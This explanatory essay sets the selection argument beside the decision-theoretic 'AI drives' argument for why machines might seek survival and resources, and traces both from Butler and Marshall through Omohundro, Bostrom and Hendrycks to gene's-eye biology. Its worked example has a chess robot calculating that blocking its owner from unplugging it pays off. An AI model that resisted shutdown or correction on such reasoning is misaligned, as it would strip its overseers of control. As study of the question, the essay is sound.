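# Natural selection and the survival goals of machines: from Darwin among the Machines to the AI drives argument

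## Two reasons why something might act to stay in existence

Many things act in ways that keep them in existence. A bacterium swims away from poison because it descends from cells that did the same, while the cells that stayed in the poison died. A chess-playing robot that can foresee the effects of its own actions may resist being switched off because it can't win games when it is off.

Writers have turned each of these explanations into an argument about what advanced machines will do. The selection argument is that machines will come to seek survival and resources because those that don't will lose ground to those that do. The decision-theoretic argument is that almost any goal gives a machine that plans ahead a reason to seek survival and resources, even if that machine has no history of competition. (Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between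 actions, should choose given what it wants and believes.) The two arguments are easy to confuse because their predictions sound alike.

### The bacterium and the robot

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It tumbles sooner when the concentration of a harmful chemical around it rises, and later when the concentration falls. The cell therefore drifts towards cleaner water, although it has no map of the chemical and does not know that the chemical can kill it. A chain of proteins connects the sensors on its surface to the motors that drive it. The cell has this chain because, in earlier generations, cells in which it worked well left more descendants than cells in which it worked badly.

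Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was running a company called Self-Aware Systems in 2007, invented the robot. Omohundro (2008) opened a paper by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do, and answered that without special precautions it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. His reasoning depends on a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible future a number, higher for the futures that the agent prefers. A rational agent, in the economists' sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each future is if the agent takes that action. Omohundro suggested in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that for a chess program, the number might be the total of games it wins.

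Suppose a robot that values only winning chess games expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on, and its owner reaches for the plug. If the robot does nothing, it will win no more games. If it blocks the owner, it loses the time in which it would have won ten games, and the attempt succeeds nine times in ten. Its expected total is then 0.9 × 990, or 891 games. The robot therefore has a reason to block the owner even if it has no fear of death, and that reason comes from comparing possible futures.

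### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. When doctors use an antibiotic heavily in a hospital, for example, bacteria that can withstand it keep dividing while the others die, and resistant bacteria come to make up most of the population. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the three conditions that most later writers have used: individuals in the population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these features. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions do not require DNA or carbon, so anything that meets them will evolve by natural selection, whatever it is made of. They add that the conditions are minimal and that a population can meet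 them to different degrees.

Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves. If cells that avoid poison leave 1.1 descendants each per generation on average, and cells that do not avoid it leave 1.0, the two variants have fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0. A poison-avoiding cell that happens to dry out on a tabletop leaves no descendants, but the fitness of its variant is still 1.1, because fitness belongs to the type and averages over chance events in individual lives. A parasite that ruins its host can have high fitness, because fitness does not measure strength or merit.

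Small differences in fitness compound quickly. Suppose one cell in every thousand avoids the poison at the start. With the figures just given, the avoiders multiply by 1.1 to the power of 100, or roughly 13,800, over 100 generations, while the other cells only hold their number. The avoiders then make up about 93 per cent of the population. No cell chose anything or changed its behaviour in that time. The avoiders became common because they left more descendants than the other cells.

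### Final, instrumental and as-if goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as when a person listens to music simply because she enjoys it. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of people who file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they care about. For the chess robot, winning games is the final goal and staying switched on is an instrumental one.

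An agent can value survival for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that agents with minds like ours often seem to place some final value on their own survival, and that a designer could build an artificial agent that placed none on it. A person who has finished everything she set out to do will usually still want to live, but by this reasoning a robot whose only goal was to win one particular game would have no reason to stay on once it had won.

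An as-if goal is an aim that we ascribe to something because it behaves as though it had that aim, without claiming that it represents the aim. Gardeners say that a seedling on a windowsill "wants" the light, which helps predict which way it will bend. The bacterium's as-if goal is to get away from poison. Such talk can mislead when people take it literally, and Bostrom warns in particular against reading human motives into machines, as people do when they complain that the car didn't want to start.

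How we should read some of Omohundro's claims depends on whether a goal is real or as-if. In a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to keep itself from being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. He applied the same logic to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria. This is plausible for a company, whose directors can reason through the argument at a meeting. A bacterium can't reason. It behaves as if it had because selection removed the cells that behaved otherwise, so the bacterium and the robot can do the same thing for different reasons.

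Omohundro's word for what the robot has is "drive". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses it for a tendency that will be present in an AI system unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thinks the word is short and evocative but a little unfortunate, because it suggests something like hunger, a pull that willpower may or may not resist. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return. Below, "drive" has only Omohundro's meaning.

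### The two arguments

According to the selection argument, machines will differ from one another, and designs that act to survive, gather resources and get themselves copied will tend to outlast and outnumber those that do not. After enough rounds of copying, most machines will therefore have these tendencies, whether or not anybody meant them to.

The best-known recent version is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects competition between companies and between armed forces to weaken human control over which AI systems spread. He expects the systems that spread best to be selfish. In an interview, which Boudry and Friederich quote, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever similarly said that if people program advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection will favour the systems that put their own survival first.

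The decision-theoretic argument starts from a single machine that plans, choosing the actions that best serve its goals. Whatever those goals are, it can nearly always serve them better if it continues to exist and has more resources, so it will seek both. On survival, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same instrumental ones.

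The selection argument applies to a population whose members vary and are copied, given enough time for the copies to accumulate. The members need not plan or want anything. The decision-theoretic argument applies even to a single, newly built agent, if it has goals for the future and some grasp of what will happen if it no longer exists. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, was explicit that he expected the same pressures on any system that acts to accomplish goals, however it was built. It might consist of neural networks or theorem provers, or come from a genetic algorithm (a search method that imitates natural selection).

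The arguments also differ in whether they account for protection against new dangers. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro illustrated this with a story about a bird. When he was younger, his family had a car with a shiny bumper, and a male bird took its reflection for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Omohundro reasoned that if birds had lived among such bumpers for many generations, males that ignored them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. Selection had prepared the bird for real rivals, which its ancestors had met, but not for reflections in chrome. He thought that a machine that examines its own weaknesses would try to deal with dangers that neither it nor any predecessor had met. In the same way, the chess robot can resist being unplugged the first time anyone tries it.

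Writers often use both kinds of reasoning. In a story about how competition might shape AI systems, Hendrycks explains that many of them will develop self-preservation "since their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function." This is the decision-theoretic argument, although the paper's title refers to the selection argument. The two can be combined, because a population of machines could contain planners. But a reader could accept Hendrycks's conclusion because of that sentence without accepting anything about natural selection.

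### Which argument came first

The selection argument is much older than the other. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin trace discussion of self-reproducing machines back to the mid-1600s and find that it increased in the nineteenth century, after the Industrial Revolution and Darwin's book. For more than a hundred years after Butler, people who predicted that machines would displace us mostly reasoned as he did, that machines would evolve as animals do. This is a judgement based on the examples historians have collected, not a count.

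Omohundro changed the usual form of the prediction. He presented his first paper on the subject, "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. He said there that a programmer might set out to write a chess program and find that "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off". *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper that opens with the robot, went online that November and appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Four years later, Bostrom set out the claim in the form that most philosophers now discuss, and credited Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" on it.

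In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Maarten Boudry, one of the two philosophers quoted above, complained that most commentators on catastrophic AI risk appeal to instrumental convergence and pay surprisingly little attention to the older argument from evolution. Boudry has published on evolutionary scenarios himself, so he has a stake in the matter, but his description of what AI safety researchers usually cite is fair.

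When the usual argument changed, so did the objections that count against it. Omohundro reported in 2016 that critics still told him his reasoning "only applies to evolved systems". Boudry and Friederich summarise a similar objection made in 2019 by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun: humans crave dominance because natural selection made them so, and machines have no such past, so there is no reason to expect the craving in machines. Someone who relies on the selection argument has to answer this by showing that machines do or will undergo natural selection. Someone who relies on the decision-theoretic argument can accept everything the objection says about the past and still expect the chess robot to resist being unplugged. A critic of that argument would have to show that the machine has no goals of the relevant kind, that it does not plan for them, or that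 its designers have found a goal that does not lead it to resist being switched off.

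## Victorian and early modern predictions that machines would evolve past us

Samuel Butler thought about machines much as a breeder thinks about livestock. In December 1862, about six months before *Darwin Among the Machines*, he published a dialogue about Darwin in the Christchurch *Press*. In the dialogue, which opens his posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), one speaker explains natural selection using the colony's animals. The settlers' cats had multiplied by eating the quail. Once the quail ran short, the speaker says, famine would kill the weaker and less cunning cats and leave a stronger breed. He compares this to culling a flock of sheep. Darwin obtained a copy and sent it to a magazine editor, recommending it as a clear and accurate account of his theory.

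Butler had something like selective breeding in mind when he wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Famine leaves cats that are good at finding food, but a farmer who keeps the sheep with the best fleeces gets more wool, even if his sheep become worse at looking after themselves. On Butler's account, a machine design spreads because people find it useful.

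### Butler's premises

Butler's argument begins with how fast machines improve. In 1863 he compared the lever, which he took to be the ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time, and saw no comparable advance among animals or plants. He returned to the point in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), where three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", present a treatise by a writer from the imaginary country of the title. The writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and asks how far machines have come in the last thousand. If the twenty million years were a single year, the last thousand would take up about 26 minutes. He says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something different.

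Butler also observed that engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves. The governor on a steam engine, for example, closes the valve when the engine runs too fast. He expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for us.

Machines already helped to make other machines in Butler's time, as when a lathe cut the screws for another lathe. In 1863 he called machinery the parent of machines "often after its own kind". In 1872 a fictional writer in his novel Erewhon suggested that nearly all machines had been produced by other machines.

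The remaining premise is that people improve machines because it pays them to do so, which is why nobody stops the process. The Erewhonian writer complains about the labour and thought they spend on making machines "breed better and better". In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin describe the result as co-evolution driven by market economics. A mill owner who buys a faster loom can undersell his neighbour, who must then buy one too, even if neither wants machines to rule the world.

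Butler concluded that we would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. He thought we might live comfortably, since the machines would need people to feed them, mend them and help produce their young, and would therefore treat us as a sensible farmer treats his stock. But his letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. He wrote that if people called this impossible, it would prove that our servitude had already begun.

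These premises give some reason to expect machines to become more capable and more numerous for as long as people profit from them, but no reason to expect them to try to survive or gather resources. Butler did not predict in 1863 that they would. The successors he imagined come to rule us without wanting to. They have no avarice or ambition, and enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". Human attendants bring them fuel out of self-interest.

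*Erewhon* comes closer to the modern argument. A writer in the novel claims that machines have "preyed upon" people's preference for material comfort over spiritual good. Taylor and Dorin read this as a fear that machines would evolve into parasites, spreading because people can't resist them even when machines harm them. A machine could spread this way while only behaving as if it had a goal. The Erewhonian writer would not accept that this makes it very different from us. His example is a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots across the floor and up the wall to the window. If we call that behaviour merely mechanical, he argues, we may have to say the same of our own.

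Even if he is right that no sharp line separates a potato from a person, the two behave differently. A potato in a sealed cellar will also grow towards a lamp, but a person looking for a way out would ignore the lamp.

Scholars disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or to mock him. Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their book on self-replicating machines, traces some of the uncertainty to Butler's style, which the novelist E. M. Forster admired for muddling the actual with the impossible. We can still ask whether Butler's premises support his conclusion, whatever he intended.

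### Whether machines must reproduce alone

In his 1863 letter, Butler partly accepted the obvious objection that machines do not reproduce. He joked that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines", and admitted that machines would depend on us to continue their species until they developed reproductive organs of a kind we could hardly imagine.

By 1872, when he published *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler had a better answer to the objection that machines cannot reproduce. A fictional Erewhonian writer in the book says that machines only appear to lack a reproductive system. Many plants cannot set seed until a bee carries their pollen, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet nobody concludes that these plants or ants have no means of reproduction. He compares a complicated machine to "a city or society", whose parts come from many other machines. One steam engine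 cannot make another, but foundries, lathes and drills together can, and they can also make more foundries, lathes and drills.

This answer meets the objection that machines cannot evolve, because none of Lewontin's three conditions requires an individual to copy itself. Steam engines differed in design, manufacturers built more of some designs than others, and new engines resembled old ones because engineers worked from the same drawings. But it does not follow that machines will escape our control. Flowers that attract bees set more seed, so over generations flowers come to suit bees. Machines that need people to copy them will likewise come to suit people, or at least what people buy. Critics of modern selection arguments make a similar point about domestication.

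The botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, had made a similar comparison in 1860. He asked readers to imagine that boats could breed. Owners would alter their rudders and rigs and choose the best boats for each purpose, until one ancestral boat had given rise to skiffs and sloops. Gray called this natural selection, although in his example the owners do the choosing. In 1910 an editorial in *Century Path*, a Theosophical newsletter, objected to such comparisons, arguing that technology develops only through conscious human selection. Humans do make the choices, but this does not show that selection is absent, since farmers also choose consciously and their flocks still change.

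### Machines as parts of the body

Butler also attacked his own letter in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work"), which he sent from London and the *Press* printed in July 1865. He presented it as the thoughts that come with a late glass of whisky. He wrote that an earlier correspondent, meaning himself, had been wrong to "animalise" machines and to expect them to triumph over mankind.

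Butler now saw machines as extra limbs. An ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and its descendants went on adding to their bodies until they became vertebrate "machinate" mammals. He counted an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once. He said that natural selection had preserved these new limbs. It still operated, but now on people and their societies, which did better or worse according to their tools. He concluded, comically, that the rich are a more highly organised species than the poor because they can attach more limbs to themselves.

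The watch appears in both of Butler's pieces. In 1863 it is a "little animal" that may drive the clock to extinction, and in 1865 it is a part of its owner that matters more to him than a good deal of his hair. The facts about watches are the same in both, so choosing between the descriptions depends on whether a machine can spread while the people who use it do worse. A limb normally gains nothing from the decline of its body, but a parasite can multiply while its host weakens. Butler treats machines as more like parasites in *Erewhon*, where he worries that they prey on us and suggests that they might "so equalise men's powers" that the weak would survive as easily as the strong, and the human body would waste away.

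Butler never settled the matter. He wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" before "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of his 1863 argument, but they appeared in the reverse order in July 1865, "The Mechanical Creation" in a London journal on the 1st and "Lucubratio Ebria" in the *Press* on the 29th. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he explained that "Lucubratio Ebria", which took a different view of machines, had become the basis for several pages of the novel, so the book contains both the prophecy and a reply to it.

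### Marshall's machine and its fuel

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, who later helped found neoclassical economics, described machines that evolve without a breeder. He was then a young fellow of a Cambridge college and read four papers to the Grote Club, a university discussion society. In the third, "Ye Machine", he asked how far a mechanism could do what a mind does.

Marshall imagined a device with sensors, moving parts and a brain made of wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine joins them with a loose band. The band tightens each time this happens again, until turning one wheel tends to turn the other. If one wheel turns when the machine touches something hot and another turns when it draws back, the machine will in time draw back from heat more readily. Taylor and Dorin call this a form of associative learning. Marshall added that the machine could learn from good and bad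 results, and could develop instincts that kept it in the states it desired.

He then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would have the least trouble getting fuel and other supplies, and so would be likely to keep running the longest. He said that natural selection would then be "in full operation", and stressed that it needs only mechanical causes.

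This passage contains the three conditions that Lewontin listed a century later. The fuel supply, rather than a farmer or customer, culls the machines, as famine culled Butler's cats. Selection produces useful machines in Butler's letter, but in Marshall's paper it produces machines that are good at getting fuel and keeping themselves running, two of the tendencies that recent writers expect selection to produce in AI.

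Marshall said that the machines with more fuel would run for longer, but he did not say that they would leave more copies. A machine that hoarded coal for a thousand years and never built another would have a fitness of zero. We can supply the missing step by assuming that a machine that runs for longer builds more machines. Suppose each machine builds one copy for every year it runs, and one type finds enough fuel for three years and another enough for two. If we start with one machine of each type, the tenth generation of descendants will contain 59,049 of the first type and 1,024 of the second.

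Later in the paper Marshall described another way for a machine to get fuel. He gave it a second level of machinery, the Cerebrum, which let it work through a sequence of future events before acting. He wrote that a very powerful machine of this kind might discover laws of nature unknown to us, and "might set to work to dig for its own coal" where nobody had heard of any. Such a machine could find coal by reasoning, even if none of its ancestors had ever dug for it.

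Marshall therefore had something close to both explanations, the one for the bacterium and the one for Omohundro's chess robot. He lacked part of the decision-theoretic argument, because he never claimed that a machine would have reason to dig for coal whatever its goals were.

He also thought that natural selection might help machines to cooperate and communicate ideas, and might give them strong powers of sympathy and a moral character. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects the same process to make machines selfish.

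The club's members at the time included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn, but few people heard the paper, and it did not appear in print until 1994, when the historian Tiziano Raffaelli edited it. The novelists and scientists who wrote about evolving machines in the meantime almost certainly did not know of it.

### Work, scarcity and war

In *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that would replace people by doing their work better. The chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race" sets an optimist named Trost against a narrator who foresees machines that can supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Unskilled workers lose their places first, and the most learned follow. Selection happens through competition over work, in which machines have the advantage because they do not carry the burden of consciousness, which may be only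 an "idle parasite". At most, Eliot's machines behave as if they had goals. They fill the planet and hold "mute discussions" without being aware of anything. Butler suspected her of taking the idea from *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached it independently, since she knew Darwin's work well.

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed hollow globes in space. Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes them as about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. The globes would grow and build new globes. As they multiplied, they would come to differ and compete for scarce sunlight and material from asteroids and meteors, until the pressure drove some adventurous colony out of the solar system.

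Like Marshall's machines, the globes vary, reproduce and need resources. But people live in them and can see a shortage coming and decide to leave. Bernal's prediction does not depend on natural selection, because it holds even if no globe dies out and the emigrants simply plan ahead. He also did not expect artificial life to displace us. He thought people would keep it as an aid to their own activities and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

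In Anatoly Dneprov's story *Crabs on the Island* (1958), an inventor releases one self-copying metal crab on a desert island, along with supplies of metal for it to feed on. He wants its descendants to compete until they evolve into more effective weapons. He sets up the contest, but the crabs determine the winners by fighting each other. In the end a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

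Of these stories, Dneprov's comes closest to the selection argument. The inventor wanted crabs that were good weapons, but selection on the island favored crabs that got hold of metal, and for most of the story these were the same crabs. The first crab already needed metal to make copies, so selection did not create the appetite for it, but it made later crabs better at getting metal from any source, including their maker.

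Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) comes closer to showing selection by war. At the end of a long conflict, the Western side builds killer robots that can repair and manufacture themselves, choosing the first designs for their ability to kill enemy soldiers. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so people leave them to reproduce alone, and they begin to design their own successors, including types that look human. From that point the story relies more on design than on selection, because what the new robots do depends on what the robots that designed them were trying to achieve.

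In two stories from American magazines, machines improve by designing their successors. S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) begins with people who build and service machines, and ends with machines that design their own offspring and replace the human race. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), invaders from another solar system attack Earth, and the machines respond by designing a superintelligent machine, which leads to even better ones. The last of these defeats the invaders, but by then no humans are left. War creates the pressure to improve in Campbell's story, but the improvements come from deliberate redesign. In Wright's story, no particular pressure selects among the machines once people are no longer involved.

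### Evolution as a climb

Wright and Campbell did not need selection because they saw evolution as a climb from lower forms to higher ones, with machines as the next step. Wright presented the takeover as inevitable. One of Campbell's last two humans is comforted that machines will continue evolution in "a better flesh", which does not sicken or decay. In *Second Variety*, a character wonders whether the robots are "the race to come after man". Bernal similarly called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and mechanical man the true continuation of evolution, but his account of competing globes does not depend on that belief.

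Natural selection has no such direction, and the variants it favours may be simpler than their ancestors. Fish that live in dark caves, for instance, have lost their sight. Lewontin's conditions do not imply that a more intelligent form must follow a less intelligent one.

Butler argued both from selection and from a historical sequence. His remark about subservience to human use is about selection, and so is his account of watches replacing clocks. But he also described a series in which plants developed from minerals, animals followed plants, and machines now follow animals. In *Erewhon* the writer adds that there was once a time when fire was "the end of all things", and later a time when rocks and water were. This history is a reason not to assume that change will stop with us, but not a reason to expect machines to come next, because a list of what followed what does not explain why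 any of it happened. The premise that machines develop quickly has a similar weakness. The progress from lever to steamship shows how quickly human engineers improved machines, but it is little evidence of what machines would become if people stopped choosing between them.

Eliot kept the idea that machines would succeed people but dropped the idea that this would be progress. Her machines do everything people did, in silence, and the narrator regards this as a loss. Marshall relied on natural selection throughout the passage about fuel. His machines survive because they suit their surroundings, whether or not they are higher beings.

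Someone who believes that evolution is progress can say who will come after us, but not what they will want. Two of Campbell's stories show different possibilities that are consistent with this belief. In *The Last Evolution*, machines and humans live together peacefully. In *The Machine*, published in 1935, a thinking machine cares for a human-like people on another planet until they grow helpless and treat it as a god. It decides that its presence is bad for them and leaves, giving up everything it controls.

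### What Turing took from Butler

Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, cited *Erewhon* near the end of his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible, and said that people would at some stage have to expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". His mother later recalled that he had been particularly fond of the novel.

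Turing cited Butler for the outcome but gave different reasons for expecting it. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip our powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His machines improve because each of them goes on learning, not through breeding or competition between designs. A population whose members never die can still evolve if some leave more copies than others, but Turing did not mention copying.

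In 1950, in the paper that introduced what we now call the Turing test, Turing suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and he compared this process with evolution. He listed "The Book of the Machines" among the paper's references. The structure of the child machine corresponded to hereditary material, changes to it corresponded to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponded to natural selection. Turing thought the survival of the fittest was a slow way to measure advantages, and he hoped that an intelligent experimenter could work faster. The experimenter would decide which variants to keep, as Butler's farmer did.

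In another broadcast in 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing repeated something like Butler's premise about speed. He said that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us, but nobody worries because it would take millions of years, whereas the danger from machines, if it came at all, would probably come within a thousand. He said we might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then we would feel greatly humbled. He did not suggest that a machine might have a reason to stop us from turning it off.

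## The replicator and the selfish gene

Butler and Marshall asked which machines would survive, much as Darwin had asked which animals survive. But even the fittest animal dies, usually within a few years, while eyes and claws like its own reappear in its descendants for millions of years. Between 1963 and 1982, three biologists, W. D. Hamilton, George C. Williams and Richard Dawkins, argued that natural selection preserves genes, in the form of copies, rather than the animals themselves. This gene's-eye view of evolution gave later writers a model of something mindless that behaves as if its one goal were to spread.

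### Why genes last and bodies do not

Williams set out the argument in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), using Socrates as his example. Socrates had two sets of chromosomes, the long strands of DNA that carry the genes, one set from each parent. Whenever his body made a sperm cell, it swapped pieces between the two sets and put a single mixed set into the cell. Each of his children therefore received half of his genes in a new mixture, and his genotype, the full combination of genes he was born with, ended with him. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, a foreword to a new edition of the book, quotes Williams as writing that "meiosis and recombination destroy genotypes as surely as death". Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and recombination is the swapping. Williams added that some of Socrates' genes may still be with us.

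This matters because natural selection works by accumulation. The bacteria that avoided poison needed a hundred generations to take over their population. A genotype that exists only once can't spread this way, however good it is, but a gene can, because copies of it pass through thousands of bodies in different combinations. The gene becomes more or less common according to its average effect in all of them. If sharper claws help lions eat and therefore breed, the genes that help build sharper claws spread, and lions' claws improve. Williams and Dawkins concluded that adaptations, the features that selection has built up because of what they do, exist because they helped genes leave copies, not because they helped the animal, though most do that too.

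Williams wanted biologists to be strict about what they called an adaptation. A fox that keeps running along its own tracks in the snow flattens the snow with its paws, which makes each trip easier. Williams denied that the paws are adapted for this, because paws can't help flattening snow. Dawkins adds that selection could in principle broaden foxes' paws to make better paths, but only if each path benefited the fox that made it and its family, rather than foxes in general. If all foxes share the paths equally, a narrow-pawed fox benefits as much as a broad-pawed one, so the paths don't help genes for broad paws become more common. For the same reason, Williams distrusted explanations that appeal to the good of the species, such as the idea that old animals die to make room for young ones.

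### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist, took up Williams's argument in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and gave it terms that can apply to things other than genes. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which includes a page in a photocopier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that Dawkins called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied, as a page does when a good joke on it leads people to make more copies. Natural selection can act only on active replicators, and from here on "replicator" means an active one.

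According to Dawkins, a replicator's success depends on three properties:

- Longevity is how long the replicator lasts. In the 1982 book this means how long the type lasts in the form of copies, since no single molecule of DNA lasts long.
- Fecundity is how many copies it leaves in a given time.
- Copying-fidelity is how accurately the copies reproduce the original, including whatever made the original successful.

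A replicator with high fecundity can still die out if its copying-fidelity is low. Suppose one variant leaves 1.1 copies per generation, while its rival leaves 1.0 and makes no errors. If 2 per cent of the first variant's copies contain a damaging error, it leaves about 1.08 good copies and spreads. If 10 per cent do, it leaves 0.99 and declines, even though it makes more copies than its rival. Williams had built a similar requirement into his definition of a gene as any hereditary information for which the selection bias is "several or many times its rate of endogenous change", that is, its rate of mutation.

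This requirement also limits how big a replicator can be. In species that reproduce sexually, recombination soon breaks up a long stretch of chromosome, but a short stretch may last for thousands of generations. Dawkins joked that an accurate title for his book would have described big pieces of chromosome as slightly selfish and small pieces as more so. In asexual reproduction, offspring receive the whole genome, and he was willing to treat it as a replicator.

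Dawkins denied that an organism is a replicator, even when it reproduces asexually. In summer, an aphid gives birth without mating to daughters with the same genes as herself. If she loses a leg, her daughters still have six, but a change in her genes would pass to them. Biologists have since found that some bodily changes do pass between generations, so the distinction is less sharp than Dawkins made it.

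Dawkins called the aphid's body a vehicle, meaning a system that carries replicators and through which they succeed or fail. The philosopher David Hull thought the word made bodies sound too passive. He pointed out in 1980 that Dawkins had given replicators two roles, making copies and affecting their own survival. Hull proposed the word "interactor" for whatever fills the second role, by interacting with its surroundings in a way that makes some replicators more common than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* gives an individual deer as an example of an interactor.

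An interactor can be smaller or larger than a body, such as a sperm cell or a beehive, and sometimes it is the DNA itself. Transposons, for instance, are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in the genome. They can spread because of what they do inside the cell, even if they don't benefit the animal.

Dawkins came to think that vehicles mattered less than he had first supposed, and in 1994 he wrote that he had coined the term "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it". A spider's web affects the survival of the spider's genes just as its legs do, although the web is not part of its body, so he counted the web among the effects of those genes.

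### Hamilton's rule

Selection for whatever helps a gene to leave copies does not imply that animals will help only themselves and their young. Hamilton, a British biologist, had shown why three years before Williams's book. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) imagined a gene G that makes an animal behave altruistically, benefiting another's reproduction at a cost to its own, and a rival gene g that has no effect. He wrote that the spread of G depends not on whether the behaviour benefits the animal but on "whether it is to the benefit of the gene G".

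Relatives matter because they often carry copies of the same genes. Suppose G is rare and a bird has inherited one copy from her mother, who has one G and one g. The mother passes G to half of her young on average, so the bird's full sister has a one-half chance of carrying it too. This fraction is the coefficient of relationship, r. It is one quarter for a half-sister and one eighth for a first cousin. If b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the altruist gives up, G spreads when rb > c. Hamilton first wrote the rule in an equivalent form, in which the gain must be more than 1/r times the loss.

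Suppose G causes a bird to give up one chick of her own, which lets her full sister raise three more than she otherwise could. Then r is 1/2, b is 3 and c is 1. Since rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, G spreads.

Counting copies of the gene gives the same answer. Each of the bird's own chicks has a one-half chance of inheriting G from her, so giving up one chick loses half a copy on average. Each of her sister's chicks has a one-quarter chance, because the sister has a one-half chance of carrying G and, if she does, a one-half chance of passing it to any given chick. Three extra chicks add three quarters of a copy on average. The gene therefore gains a quarter of a copy on average, although the bird has fewer chicks. If she gave the same help to a half-sister, rb would be only 0.75 and the gene would lose copies on average.

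The rule does not favour indiscriminate help. If the bird helps neighbours at random, the extra young they raise carry G and g in the same proportions as the population, so nothing makes up for her own lost chick. Hamilton also warned that his calculation was accurate only when selection was slow, and that it did not apply to a new mutation, which the animal's siblings might not share.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, gave a general account using what he called inclusive fitness. An animal's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have if no neighbour had helped or harmed it, plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by their relatedness, r. In his model, selection tends to raise the population's average inclusive fitness, at least when animals help their neighbours rather than harm them. The same calculation limits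 selfishness, since selection favours taking food from a sibling only if the taker can use at least half of what it takes.

According to Maynard Smith, a biologist who reviewed Dawkins's work, Dawkins thought that Hamilton was wrong to try to keep the idea of fitness and should have adopted the gene's-eye view completely. In the example of the two sisters, both approaches give the same answer about whether G spreads, but they count different things. Inclusive fitness adds the sister's extra chicks to the bird's total at half value, while the gene's-eye view counts copies of G.

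### What "selfish" means

In Dawkins's sense, a gene is selfish if its effects tend to make it more common at the expense of rival versions that could occupy the same place on the chromosome. The word describes effects, not motives. Gene G is selfish because the generosity it causes in the bird tends to make G more common. Copying is an as-if goal for the gene, like the bacterium's goal of escaping from poison.

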